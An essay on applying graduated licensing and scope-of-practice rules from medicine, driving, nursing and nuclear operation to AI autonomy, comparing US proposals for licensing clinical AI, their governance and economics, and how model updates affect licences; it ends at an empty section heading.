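# Graduated licensing and scope-of-practice rules as templates for AI autonomy

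## How professions tie freedom to act to credentials, supervision and record

Under graduated licensing, a regulator lets a newcomer do a restricted version of a risky job and lifts the restrictions in stages as the newcomer gains experience and keeps a clean record. Scope-of-practice rules list the tasks a licence holder may do, for which people, and with how much supervision. Medicine, nursing and driving each use some mixture of the two. Physicians, lawyers and computer scientists have recently proposed similar treatment for artificial intelligence (AI). A system would at first need a person's approval for everything it did, would earn the freedom to do some of it alone, and could lose that freedom.

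### Three people with conditional permission

In the United States, a medical graduate spends several years as a resident, a doctor who treats patients while still in training. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for these programmes. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) require first-year residents to begin with a senior physician in the room for the key parts of each patient encounter or, in some specialties, watching live remotely. Later the senior physician need only be available, and later still may review the work afterwards. The programme director and teaching staff decide how much authority each resident gets, and they can increase supervision again for a sicker patient. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the case, is ultimately responsible throughout.

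A sixteen-year-old in California can get a provisional licence after holding a learner's permit for six months, finishing driver training, logging fifty hours of practice and passing the road test. According to California DMV's *Provisional Licensing* (2019), the holder may not normally drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. for the first twelve months. Two violation points within a year bring a 30-day restriction, and three bring a six-month suspension and a year's probation. *Teen and Novice Drivers*, a summary from the Governors Highway Safety Association, lists limits on night driving at this stage in every state but Vermont.

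A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who diagnoses and treats patients. In New Mexico, nurse practitioners may practise independently and prescribe drugs, including controlled substances, under the law in Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021). In Texas, they may prescribe only if a physician delegates the power to them. The statute in Justia's *2024 Texas Statutes* (2024) requires a written agreement that lists the drug categories it covers or excludes and provides for chart reviews and monthly meetings between nurse and physician. Yet the American Association of Nurse Practitioners lists the same entry requirements for both states (a nursing licence, a graduate degree and national certification) in its *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025) for Texas and its sheet for New Mexico.

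### The parts of a stepped licence

All three arrangements have a credential, a defined scope, some form of supervision, a record, and somebody who can withdraw permission. A newcomer starts with a credential, such as a medical degree, a road test or a nursing certificate, which serves as a forecast of how well they will perform. The record documents the results of what they have done since, and a regulator can use it to revise the forecast up or down. Medical educators use the term "entrustment" for a supervisor's decision, based on the record, to let a trainee do a named task with less checking.

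Professions also withdraw the freedom to act by degrees. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards, boards investigate complaints, hold hearings and can impose fines, public reprimands, probation, suspension or revocation. A board can also restrict a doctor's licence while the doctor retrains, so a bad record doesn't always end a career.

Of driver licensing, nurse practitioner rules and medical residency, only residency loosens supervision in response to an individual's performance. California's night limit ends after twelve months without a test of night driving, and the evidence for the fifty hours of practice is the signatures of a parent and an instructor. *Graduated licensing laws* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists the driver's eighteenth birthday as the end of the night limit in Texas and Florida. Supervision of Texas nurse practitioners never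 steps down, and AANP describes the required written protocols with a physician as "career-long". Anyone who wants a template in which freedom follows evidence is borrowing from residency and should expect its burdens, chiefly the large amount of senior people's time it takes.

### Terms that everyday speech blurs

A *licence* is permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. A public body grants it on proof of competence and can revoke it. *Privileges* are narrower and local. For example, the state licenses a surgeon, and a hospital then decides which operations she may perform there. Hospitals also review outcomes and can suspend privileges over safety concerns, according to a comparison of clinician and AI licensing by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

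The *standard of care* is the level of skill and caution below which a practitioner is legally negligent. It is separate from scope. A nurse practitioner can be negligent while staying within her scope, and she breaks the law by stepping outside it even if she treats the patient flawlessly.

An *autonomy level* is how much an AI system may do before a person must approve, review or take over. It is roughly the AI counterpart of a supervision level. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts companies' in-house AI agents, which are software that takes actions as well as answering questions, by risk. It traces this practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation. For agents, it adopts the five levels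 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. That paper's running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the request plays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
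| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user about sources and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for logins, access keys and a yes or no on the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity log or switch it off |

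Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools might check with its user constantly. This distinction fits professional terms fairly well, since taking away tools narrows an agent's scope and requiring consultation adds supervision.

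The fit is looser in one respect, because a design level describes how a developer built the agent, whereas a licence would limit how much autonomy anyone may give it. Feng and colleagues come closer to a licence with their proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent can operate.

### Licensing a practitioner and approving a product

A US patient who has a lung scan depends on two different kinds of regulator. Software may flag a suspicious spot, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees that software as a medical device. A state medical board licenses the radiologist who acts on the flag.

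Regulators approve a device for a stated purpose, based on the manufacturer's evidence that it serves that purpose acceptably. A substantially different use generally requires a new review. A professional license, by contrast, allows a person to work across a field too broad to test in full. A medical board checks a doctor's degree, exam results and supervised training, then lets the doctor use their own judgment in thousands of cases that no examiner foresaw. The board can still discipline the doctor later.

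Regulators have mostly treated medical AI as a product. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) write in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, most of them for narrow tasks. They argue that generative models strain the device framework because a single model can work across many domains. Such models already help clinicians interpret lab results, choose antibiotic doses and answer patients' questions, according to Penn LDI's account of the argument. The manufacturer is also hard to identify when one company builds the model, another fine-tunes it and a third supplies plug-ins.

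Bressman and colleagues would apply almost every part of medical licensing to AI. Systems would take "national board examinations" and then complete a supervised pilot in accredited centres, which the proposal likens to a residency. The licence would list approved functions, patient groups and degrees of autonomy. Developers would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could put a system on probation or revoke its licence.

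The two routes overlap, since the FDA keeps some watch on devices after sale and the licensing proposal would let it go on assessing AI before release. A licence would also have to be altered to fit software. State laws assume a human holder, as the law firm Quarles points out in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, and since January 2026 Oregon has expressly forbidden a "nonhuman entity" to use a nursing title. A board's threats work on a doctor partly because the doctor could lose a livelihood, whereas with software the threat has to affect a company.

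### Why permission comes in steps

Professions require years of supervision, even though a single hard pass-or-fail exam would cost less, because nobody can see competence in advance. An exam samples what a candidate knows on one day and is little guide to how the same person will cope at four in the morning with two patients getting worse. Candidates are also poor judges of themselves. Young drivers, for example, tend to overestimate their ability and underestimate the danger, according to *Young driver licensing systems in the U.S*. ACGME requires supervising assignments to last long enough for faculty to assess each resident's knowledge and skills and decide how much authority to delegate.

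Errors also harm third parties. A patient usually cannot judge a surgeon's skill beforehand, and other drivers never agreed to share the road with a beginner. *Overview of State Medical Boards* gives the harm that an incompetent or impaired physician could do to the public as the reason for regulating medicine.

Professions have to admit novices, because skill comes only with practice and a profession that admitted nobody inexperienced would eventually have no members. To limit the risk of mistakes, they compromise by extending freedom in steps. Novices start where mistakes are less likely or where someone can catch them. Teenagers are similarly allowed to drive by day before they can drive at night, and medical residents work under observation before they work alone.

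These reasons apply to AI to different degrees. A benchmark score has the same weaknesses as an exam result, and an AI system's mistakes harm patients and customers just as a professional's do. The argument from practice applies poorly, because residents improve by doing the work and a deployed language model ordinarily does not. Its parameters stay fixed until a developer trains a new version, so ten thousand supervised cases can teach the supervisors a lot about the system without changing it. By default, then, a supervised period for AI serves mainly to measure the system and only secondarily to train it. Designers can change this to some extent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that stores each human correction and retrieves it to steer later outputs, while the underlying model stays the same.

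### Two claims about permission and duty

Proposals for stepped AI autonomy rest on two independent claims. The first is that permission should grow with proof. Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, apply this to an agent that holds autonomy separately for each skill. A skill moves up a tier only if reviewers are correcting a smaller share of its outputs than before, that share has fallen below a set ceiling, and a named person authorises the move. Where a validated quality score exists, the agent must pass that too. When quality drops, the software moves the skill back down automatically.

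The evidence behind the design is thin. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, drawn from one body of professional material, with a second AI model as the grader. It showed that the software could notice a fall in quality and recover from it, but did not show whether agents promoted this way go on to do good work. Weber and Taneja also note that a low correction rate, which the design treats as proof of competence, may instead mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

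The second claim is that *duties should grow with permission*. Under "autonomy-scaled standards", the more a system may do before a person must approve, review or take over, the more requirements it and the organisations behind it must meet. Professional regulation has small examples of this. According to AANP, a New Mexico nurse practitioner with federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs must take five hours of training in managing non-cancer pain, on top of the usual continuing education.

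For AI, the claim can mean that duties increase with autonomy or that they move to someone else. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, higher autonomy calls for more rigorous governance controls. In the proposal that Penn LDI summarises, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions, and developers become liable as autonomy increases. A scheme could shift liability in this way without adding any safety checks. The shift could also make promotion to greater autonomy unattractive, because a developer facing new liability may prefer to keep a human reviewer even when the record would justify removing one.

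These questions have become practical because AI systems have already started doing the work. In 2025 Feng and colleagues described agents that resolved reported faults in software projects, shopped online and operated computers much as a person would, and agents now carry out long tasks unaided. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system handles prescription renewals. Seven months later, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still reviewing its work in the first of three phases. By October the state's experiment included pilots from four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials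 waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

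## Choosing who grants the licence

Several bodies share the job of deciding whether an American doctor is fit to practise. National organisations accredit medical schools and write the examinations, state boards issue licences, and hospitals choose which procedures each doctor may perform. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, describes how licensing began in the late nineteenth century as a response to a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners. The Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of North American medical schools, then spurred reforms that standardised training, and every state board now relies on much the same national requirements. AI systems have no such institutions, so a licensing scheme would have to create some or give the work to bodies set up for human practitioners.

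### The rival designs

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, who proposed the AI "board examinations" and "residency" in November 2025, would divide the work among several bodies. In Penn LDI's outline of the plan, a new federal digital licensing board would ideally run the framework. Leaving assessment before release to the FDA would spare developers from applying to fifty states. Health systems with AI expertise would host the supervised period. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow on its own premises, and could switch a system off. Developers would seek the licence for a base model, the general system that other companies adapt, according to Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical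 licenses instead?*

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, would give the federal government a larger role. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Bergman told Penn LDI that the office would certify autonomous systems against benchmarks drawn up with medical training and accreditation bodies, and that developers' fees would pay for it. As in the plan by Bressman's team, an AI system would first have to pass examinations and a supervised period in a clinic. States would have to accept the office's certificate but would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

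Bergman's team insists on a statute because an executive order cannot override state law. A presidential order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal review of the most powerful models before release, but Bergman thinks this review happens at the wrong level because the clinical risk arises where a clinic deploys the model.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that writes model bills for state legislatures, would have each state issue its own AI licences. Version 2.0 of its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) gives the decision to the director of the state's occupational licensing division, with a nine-member board to advise. Each licence would go to a company and have a class and an autonomy level. Class A is for clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B for systems that the FDA has cleared as devices, and Class C for therapy, coaching and monitoring that stop short of diagnosis.

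The autonomy level depends on how much the system does and how dangerous the patient's condition is. A system that diagnoses or treats on its own always needs an L3 licence, the top level, even for preventive care. A system supervised by a clinician who can intervene needs an L2 licence for any chronic, non-critical or critical condition, but for preventive care it needs one only when it orders drugs, tests or devices. A system that just gives advice needs an L1 licence only if the condition is critical or time-sensitive and people rely on the advice in place of their own judgment. Everything else is exempt, although a company can volunteer for an L0 licence to bill separately for its service.

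The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 more to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the deadline passes without a decision, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its representative swears that it meets the minimum insurance, bonding, safety and reporting requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. The Institute calls this a "shot clock" and defends it as a way to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it.

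An ordinary provisional licence lasts at least two years, unless the company earns an early upgrade, and the director may use it to limit patient numbers, locations or conditions. The director does not have to set these limits, so a company that wanted L3 could start treating patients without any of them, on the basis of its own sworn statement, because a licensing office was short of staff.

Cicero's draft also makes rules easier to loosen than to tighten. A new rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do, or creates a material barrier to entering the market, needs approval from two-thirds of the board. The director must also show in writing that there is substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that the rule is the least restrictive way to address it. Relaxing a rule requires neither the two-thirds vote nor the written showing. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the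 machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1 of the draft, posted on 25 September, which keeps the 90-day deadline and the automatic licence.

The Cicero Institute bases its case on the scarcity of care. It cites struggling rural hospitals and months-long waits for specialists, and treats delay as a harm in itself. It adds that consumer health apps already reach patients with no oversight, whereas a licensed company would have to carry malpractice insurance, giving injured patients some recourse.

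The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, deals only with prescribing. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill provides no funding and creates no federal programme, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, so the states and the FDA would have to use their existing systems.

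| Proposal | Who tests | Who licenses | Who disciplines | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The FDA before release, then accredited health systems during supervised work | A new federal digital licensing board | State medical boards, with federal coordination | Penn LDI's outline gives no source of funds |
| Bergman and colleagues | The federal office, with benchmarks from medical training and accreditation bodies | Office of Clinical AI Oversight | States enforce; the federal licence needs regular renewal | Developers, through fees |
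| Cicero Institute | The state director sets benchmarks and may accept outside accreditation | The state director, or the deadline if the director is late | The state director | Applicants and licence holders, after temporary state money |
| Healthy Technology Act | The FDA | The state authorises | No new body | No new funds |

The main disagreement is over whether competence should be judged once for the whole country. Both academic teams think it should, and Bergman would steer states away from certifying competence at all. Cicero's draft also leads towards a national result, because the first state to license a system could in effect decide for several others. A director must normally license a company that already holds an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state, unless that state's framework is materially less protective of patients. The company then skips the provisional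 period.

### Where the bills stand

No state has enacted the Cicero design. Idaho legislators introduced their version on 25 March 2026 and sent it to the House Business Committee. The official record, Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026), shows no further action. Iowa's bill got past an early stage in the House that same week. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that both legislatures have since adjourned without passing either bill.

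Critics objected to the two bills for opposite reasons. In Iowa, a lobbyist for independent physicians objected that nobody with medical training would act as a safety check, and only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). In Idaho, the complaint was too much government. Miller (2026), writing on *House Bill 945* for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, scored the bill at minus six for adding a new board, fees, fines and a surety bond of at least $50,000, all of which would be barriers between a company and its customers.

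The Idaho bill would have let an eleven-member board make rules. By August, Cicero's own text had made the board advisory and moved most decisions to the director.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and corporate members to write model bills, has posted a nearly identical text under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is a draft submitted by a member. Before it becomes official ALEC policy, a task force must debate and vote on it, and the legislators on ALEC's board must approve it.

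The Healthy Technology Act has made no visible progress either. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025, and it had no cosponsors as of April 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it as in committee in July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI newswatch* noted that an earlier Schweikert bill on the same subject died in committee without discussion.

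States are legislating about medical AI in other ways. By the end of July they had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, out of more than 280 bills, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Many of these laws cover chatbots, insurers' decisions and disclosure to patients. A developer who wants permission for its AI to practise today therefore needs a state willing to waive its rules, as Utah has done.

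### Who stands to gain

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded and funds the Cicero Institute, according to the Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026). He has promoted Caliri and Kennedy's white paper, *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, on his blog. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, calls Cicero a "pro-AI think tank" and reports no investments by Lonsdale in companies that the bill would license. Cicero also appeals to states' interests, pitching legislators an "Anti-California" strategy in which clear rules on liability and billing attract companies, jobs and capital.

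The academic teams have interests too, though milder ones. University hospitals are the obvious candidates to run the accredited centres, and Bressman has said that academic health systems should lead in producing the evidence. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports a similar proposal from Bakul Patel, a senior regulatory director at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians. The commercial connection is more direct here, because Google develops the kind of model that such a scheme would cover.

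Other developers also want a national licence. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that companies selling AI agents for health care are lobbying federal officials for one because approval in each state slows them down. The academics may still be right about national standards, but this lobbying suggests that developers will press for the single application and may resist the demanding test that Bergman attaches to it.

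Doctors have the most to lose from a licence that lets software work alone. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, explains its adopted policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. It would rather have the FDA oversee generative AI according to risk. That position protects patients from untested software and doctors from a new competitor, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose matters more to its supporters.

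### What licensing does to quality and price

All of these plans are based on the assumption that licensing improves the quality of work. Economists studying human occupations have found that licensing raises prices more often than it improves quality.

Morris Kleiner, a labour economist at the University of Minnesota, has produced much of the evidence. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. States with stricter licensing had higher dental prices and better-paid dentists, but their recruits' teeth were no better. Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that state limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no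 effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to count both the costs and the benefits of licensing, including any gain in quality that customers were willing to pay for. They put the average net loss at about 12 per cent of the total value that the occupation creates for its workers and customers. Their method compares occupations that some states license and others do not. Every state licenses physicians, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if anyone could practise medicine.

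*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) comes closer to that question. It compares American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Many midwives of the period had little formal training, so even a modest requirement could keep out dangerous practitioners or make them learn.

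The studies suggest that introducing a basic test helps where none exists, but that adding further requirements mostly protects existing practitioners. Clinical AI in 2026 looks more like midwifery in 1900 than dentistry in 2000, because it has no common test. This favours a licence that requires a real safety examination, and is a reason to be suspicious of any later requirement that a developer could meet with money alone.

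Strict licensing would also affect prices differently. Strict rules for dentists reduce the number of dentists, but one licensed AI system can treat any number of patients. A large developer could spread the cost of an examination and a supervised trial over millions of visits, while a small one might never apply. High prices would then result from having only two or three licensed companies, even with no shortage of appointments.

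### Competitors on the board

In the 2000s, dentists in North Carolina began complaining to their state licensing board about salons and kiosks that whitened teeth for less than dentists charged. Few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent the whiteners and their suppliers at least 47 letters telling them to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the cheaper services disappeared.

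In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the Federal Trade Commission, which had brought an antitrust case against the board. States are normally immune from federal antitrust law when they regulate a market. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates shares that immunity only if state officials actively supervise it.

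Medical boards that disciplined AI would face a similar temptation. Doctors hold most seats on a typical board. Bergman argues that only "autonomous substitution", in which software handles part of a patient's care with little or no supervision, can add enough capacity to close the doctor shortage, and any system that did this would take over work that doctors now bill for. The shortage weakens the temptation, since an overbooked doctor loses little when software takes over routine renewals. The temptation would grow stronger if AI moved into well-paid work or if the shortage ended.

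Perrone reports that Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, thinks resistance to medical AI already comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. The dental case shows that such fears can drive a board's decisions, but not that they usually do. A worried competitor's objection may also be correct. Renewing a drug is dangerous if the patient's kidneys have failed since the last prescription, even if the doctor who points this out has a financial reason to object.

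### A board friendly to developers

Cicero responds to the dentists by making new limits on AI prescribing hard to pass. Such a limit needs a two-thirds vote of the advisory board, or six of its nine members. Four members must be licensed health care providers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. If all four clinicians and the public member wanted a new limit, they would still need the vote of one of the experts. The same threshold may apply to a demanding entry benchmark, because the text includes benchmarks among the rules that can form a barrier to the market.

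The governor appoints every member and can remove any of them without giving a reason. The draft does not bar people who work for or invest in licensed companies from serving, although a state's general ethics laws might. It also prevents other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed AI service. A medical board, for example, could not order its own doctors to double-check an L3 system's prescriptions, even if it had evidence that they should.

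Without a two-thirds vote, the director can still investigate a company, fine it, or suspend its licence when its results get worse. A determined director could therefore police individual companies quite firmly, but would struggle to turn lessons from those cases into a general rule.

Money could weaken that determination. Cicero's director and Bergman's federal office would both get most of their funding from fees charged to the companies they regulate. Medical boards are funded by doctors' fees too, but they collect from thousands of doctors, so losing one barely affects the budget. A state with four licensed AI companies paying equal fees would lose a quarter of that income by revoking one licence. A state that had used its licence to attract the companies would have another reason to hesitate before revoking one.

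Utah already has an oversight body without incumbents. Perrone reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the state's prescribing pilot, which its medical board has asked officials to halt. Bressman objects that companies in the pilot define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and promise to study performance after launch. A board can end up accepting a developer's benchmarks and promises without any corruption, simply because the developer understands the product and has the data.

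### Where the expertise would come from

A board that excluded everyone with a stake in the outcome could not judge the work. It needs a clinician to see that a prescription renewal is unsafe for a patient with a new stomach ulcer, and an engineer to work out whether last week's update changed how the system handles ulcers. Most people with either skill earn their living in medicine or AI.

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) raised this doubt in the same issue of *JAMA Internal Medicine* as the proposal by Bressman's team. The editorial calls the idea "a clever thought experiment" and accepts much of its logic. Generative models make errors that resemble human ones, such as lapses of judgment. But existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, and a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential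 for harm before anyone used it. The editors write that medical boards are well placed to license people, but that it "remains to be seen" whether a comparable body could acquire the necessary expertise in AI. They also call it a "thorny question" who would take responsibility for a model's decisions and be liable for its errors.

The Supreme Court's dental ruling offers a partial solution. It lets states keep practitioners on licensing boards if an official who does not work in the market reviews the substance of the boards' decisions and can veto or change them. In a similar system for AI, doctors and engineers would give advice, and a public official with no stake in either industry would decide. Bergman's federal office could work this way. Cicero's director could too, if the draft did not require the board's consent for the one kind of rule that developers would most want to stop.

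An official who cannot evaluate the advice will tend to follow whichever expert is more confident, so the office would also need its own technical staff and its own access to test results. State medical boards manage without much of this because they can borrow standards from national bodies such as the National Board of Medical Examiners. An equivalent for AI would have to be independent of the developers, and would write and run the tests for every state. Congress shows little sign of creating one. In the meantime, Bressman advises states that experiment with AI licences to agree on shared standards and not to let developers set the terms.

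## Choosing what holds the licence and who answers for it

A medical licence names one person. Her knowledge changes over time, but the board still treats her as the same doctor, and her disciplinary record stays with her when she changes jobs. An AI prescribing system lacks this continuity because the model's developer, the company that adapts it and the clinic that uses it can each change their part at any time. The licensing body therefore has to decide what the licence should name.

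### Five possible holders

Bressman's team would license the base model, so that one approval could cover many products. But a base model's behaviour depends heavily on what other companies build around it. The same model may answer cautiously under one set of instructions and prescribe freely under another, and it will make different mistakes depending on whether it can see a patient's lab results.

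The FDA has tentatively suggested a more modest role for base models. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency asks 26 questions, some of them about "master files" for foundation models (another name for base models). A developer could use a master file to give the FDA confidential information about its model. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its recipe private but the FDA needs to know what is in it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing the information would not authorise any medical use. The company behind each device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

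A licence for one fixed version would be more exact, since examiners would know which model they had tested, but it could lapse without the clinic noticing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models change weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs use. It cites a comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023, which found that the share of its code that ran directly had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent with no change of version. Much of the drop came from formatting marks the model had begun to put around its code. The code was not necessarily worse, but a program that expected code without them would have failed.

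The assembled product consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and the data it can reach. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) explains that changing any of these can alter a regulated product's behaviour without visibly changing its own code. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore argues that validation must cover the complete deployed configuration each time it changes. Researchers rarely test even the first configuration so thoroughly. Of the 705 studies that the review mapped, 173 had confirmed validation on outside data, and only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

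Bergman's proposal ties the licence to a place as well. In his example, reported by Penn LDI, a system is licensed for a defined scope in one rural health centre, and the licence needs renewal every year or two. The institution has to test the system on its own patients because a vendor's good results may not carry over, and Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as a cautionary example.

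Cicero's draft would instead license a company. A company is easy to identify, insure and fine, but it can change almost everything about its product while the name on the licence stays the same.

| Holder | What would void or reopen the licence | Who could face sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Retraining or replacing the model; changes to products built on it would not count | The model's developer |
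| Fixed version | Any change to the model, however small | The developer, or whoever altered the version |
| Assembled product | A change to the model, instructions, tools or data access that nobody approved in advance | The company that assembles and sells it |
| Deploying institution | A new site, or the loss of the staff and checks that justified permission | The hospital or clinic |
| Developer | Insolvency, a change of owner or a breakdown in its testing; ordinary updates would not count | The whole company |

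The assembled product is the best choice to hold the licence, because it treats the patient. One named company should answer for the whole product. An injured patient would then have a single party to sue, and that company could recover money from its suppliers under their contracts. Hospitals would still grant or refuse the product privileges. A hospital that assembled its own product would answer for it in the same way.

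### Licences tied to a machine

Some human licences are already tied to particular equipment. A US nuclear reactor operator's licence covers one plant and only the controls listed in the licence. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the federal regulations, the operator cannot transfer the licence, which expires after six years or when she leaves the job. If she works too few shifts in a quarter, she must complete at least 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction before resuming. She also takes an operating test every year, and her training must cover changes to the plant's design and procedures.

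When the plant's design changes, the operator gets more training and testing but keeps her licence. Similarly, when a clinic changes its record system, an AI scheme could require the product to be tested with the new system before the product works alone again. A newer reactor rule, *Conditions of operator and senior operator licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows one licence to cover several facilities. This might suit a chain of clinics that all use the same software and procedures.

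The eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires pilots to hold a separate "type rating" to command certain aircraft, including large ones and jets. Under another eCFR rule, applicants who have trained in a simulator but lack the required experience must either perform specified tasks in the real aircraft or accept a rating that bars them from commanding that type. An AI system that has performed well only on simulated patients is in much the same position, and a regulator could license it to work only with a clinician in charge.

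These rules deal with one change at a time, since the operator stays the same when the plant gets a new pump. With AI, the "operator" can also change overnight.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA can approve some updates to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, describing the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer later finds that the plan lists a change and that the update followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets, it can release the update without a new submission. Otherwise, it must work out whether the ordinary rules require one, and they usually do.

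The agency's example is software that highlights possible cancers while a doctor uses a special imaging drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that runs 20 per cent faster and is equally accurate can go straight to hospitals. A version for a different dose of the drug needs a new submission, because the plan did not mention doses.

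At least one manufacturer has used such a plan to make a substantial update to its software, Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. Before release, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse in subgroups of patients, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Only 28 of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

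Change control plans suit narrow devices, because a manufacturer can list a few specific changes and test each one. When the developer of a general model retrains it, nobody can list everything that will change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures "leakage", the rate at which an update changes decisions outside its declared scope. A medical update could change a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass an accuracy test if the new answers were right about as often as the old ones. The paper reports this kind of result in updates to its two main models and in ten publicly available fine-tuned models. In a clinic, average accuracy could stay the same even though some patients who used to get the right drug now get the wrong one.

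The paper proposes a certificate that sets an upper limit on leakage. The measure counts improvements as leakage too, so a regulator would still need an ordinary accuracy test. With both, a company could update how its product handles diabetes drugs and show that its blood-pressure decisions had barely changed.

A stricter proposal, *Recursive Governance* (2026), would suspend an AI agent as soon as its provider released a new model and reinstate it only after fresh validation. This is sensible when the update introduces a fault, but when it fixes a dangerous one, the clinic must either close the service or keep using a version it knows is unsafe.

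The reactor rules suggest a better response to unplanned changes. The product would keep its licence but return to supervised work for a fixed number of cases, as the operator does for 40 hours. Its earlier record would still count, though less if the update had changed many of its decisions. The licence would also have to require suppliers to announce updates, because a clinic cannot test a change it doesn't know about, and to keep the old version running in the meantime.

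### A thousand doctors or one model

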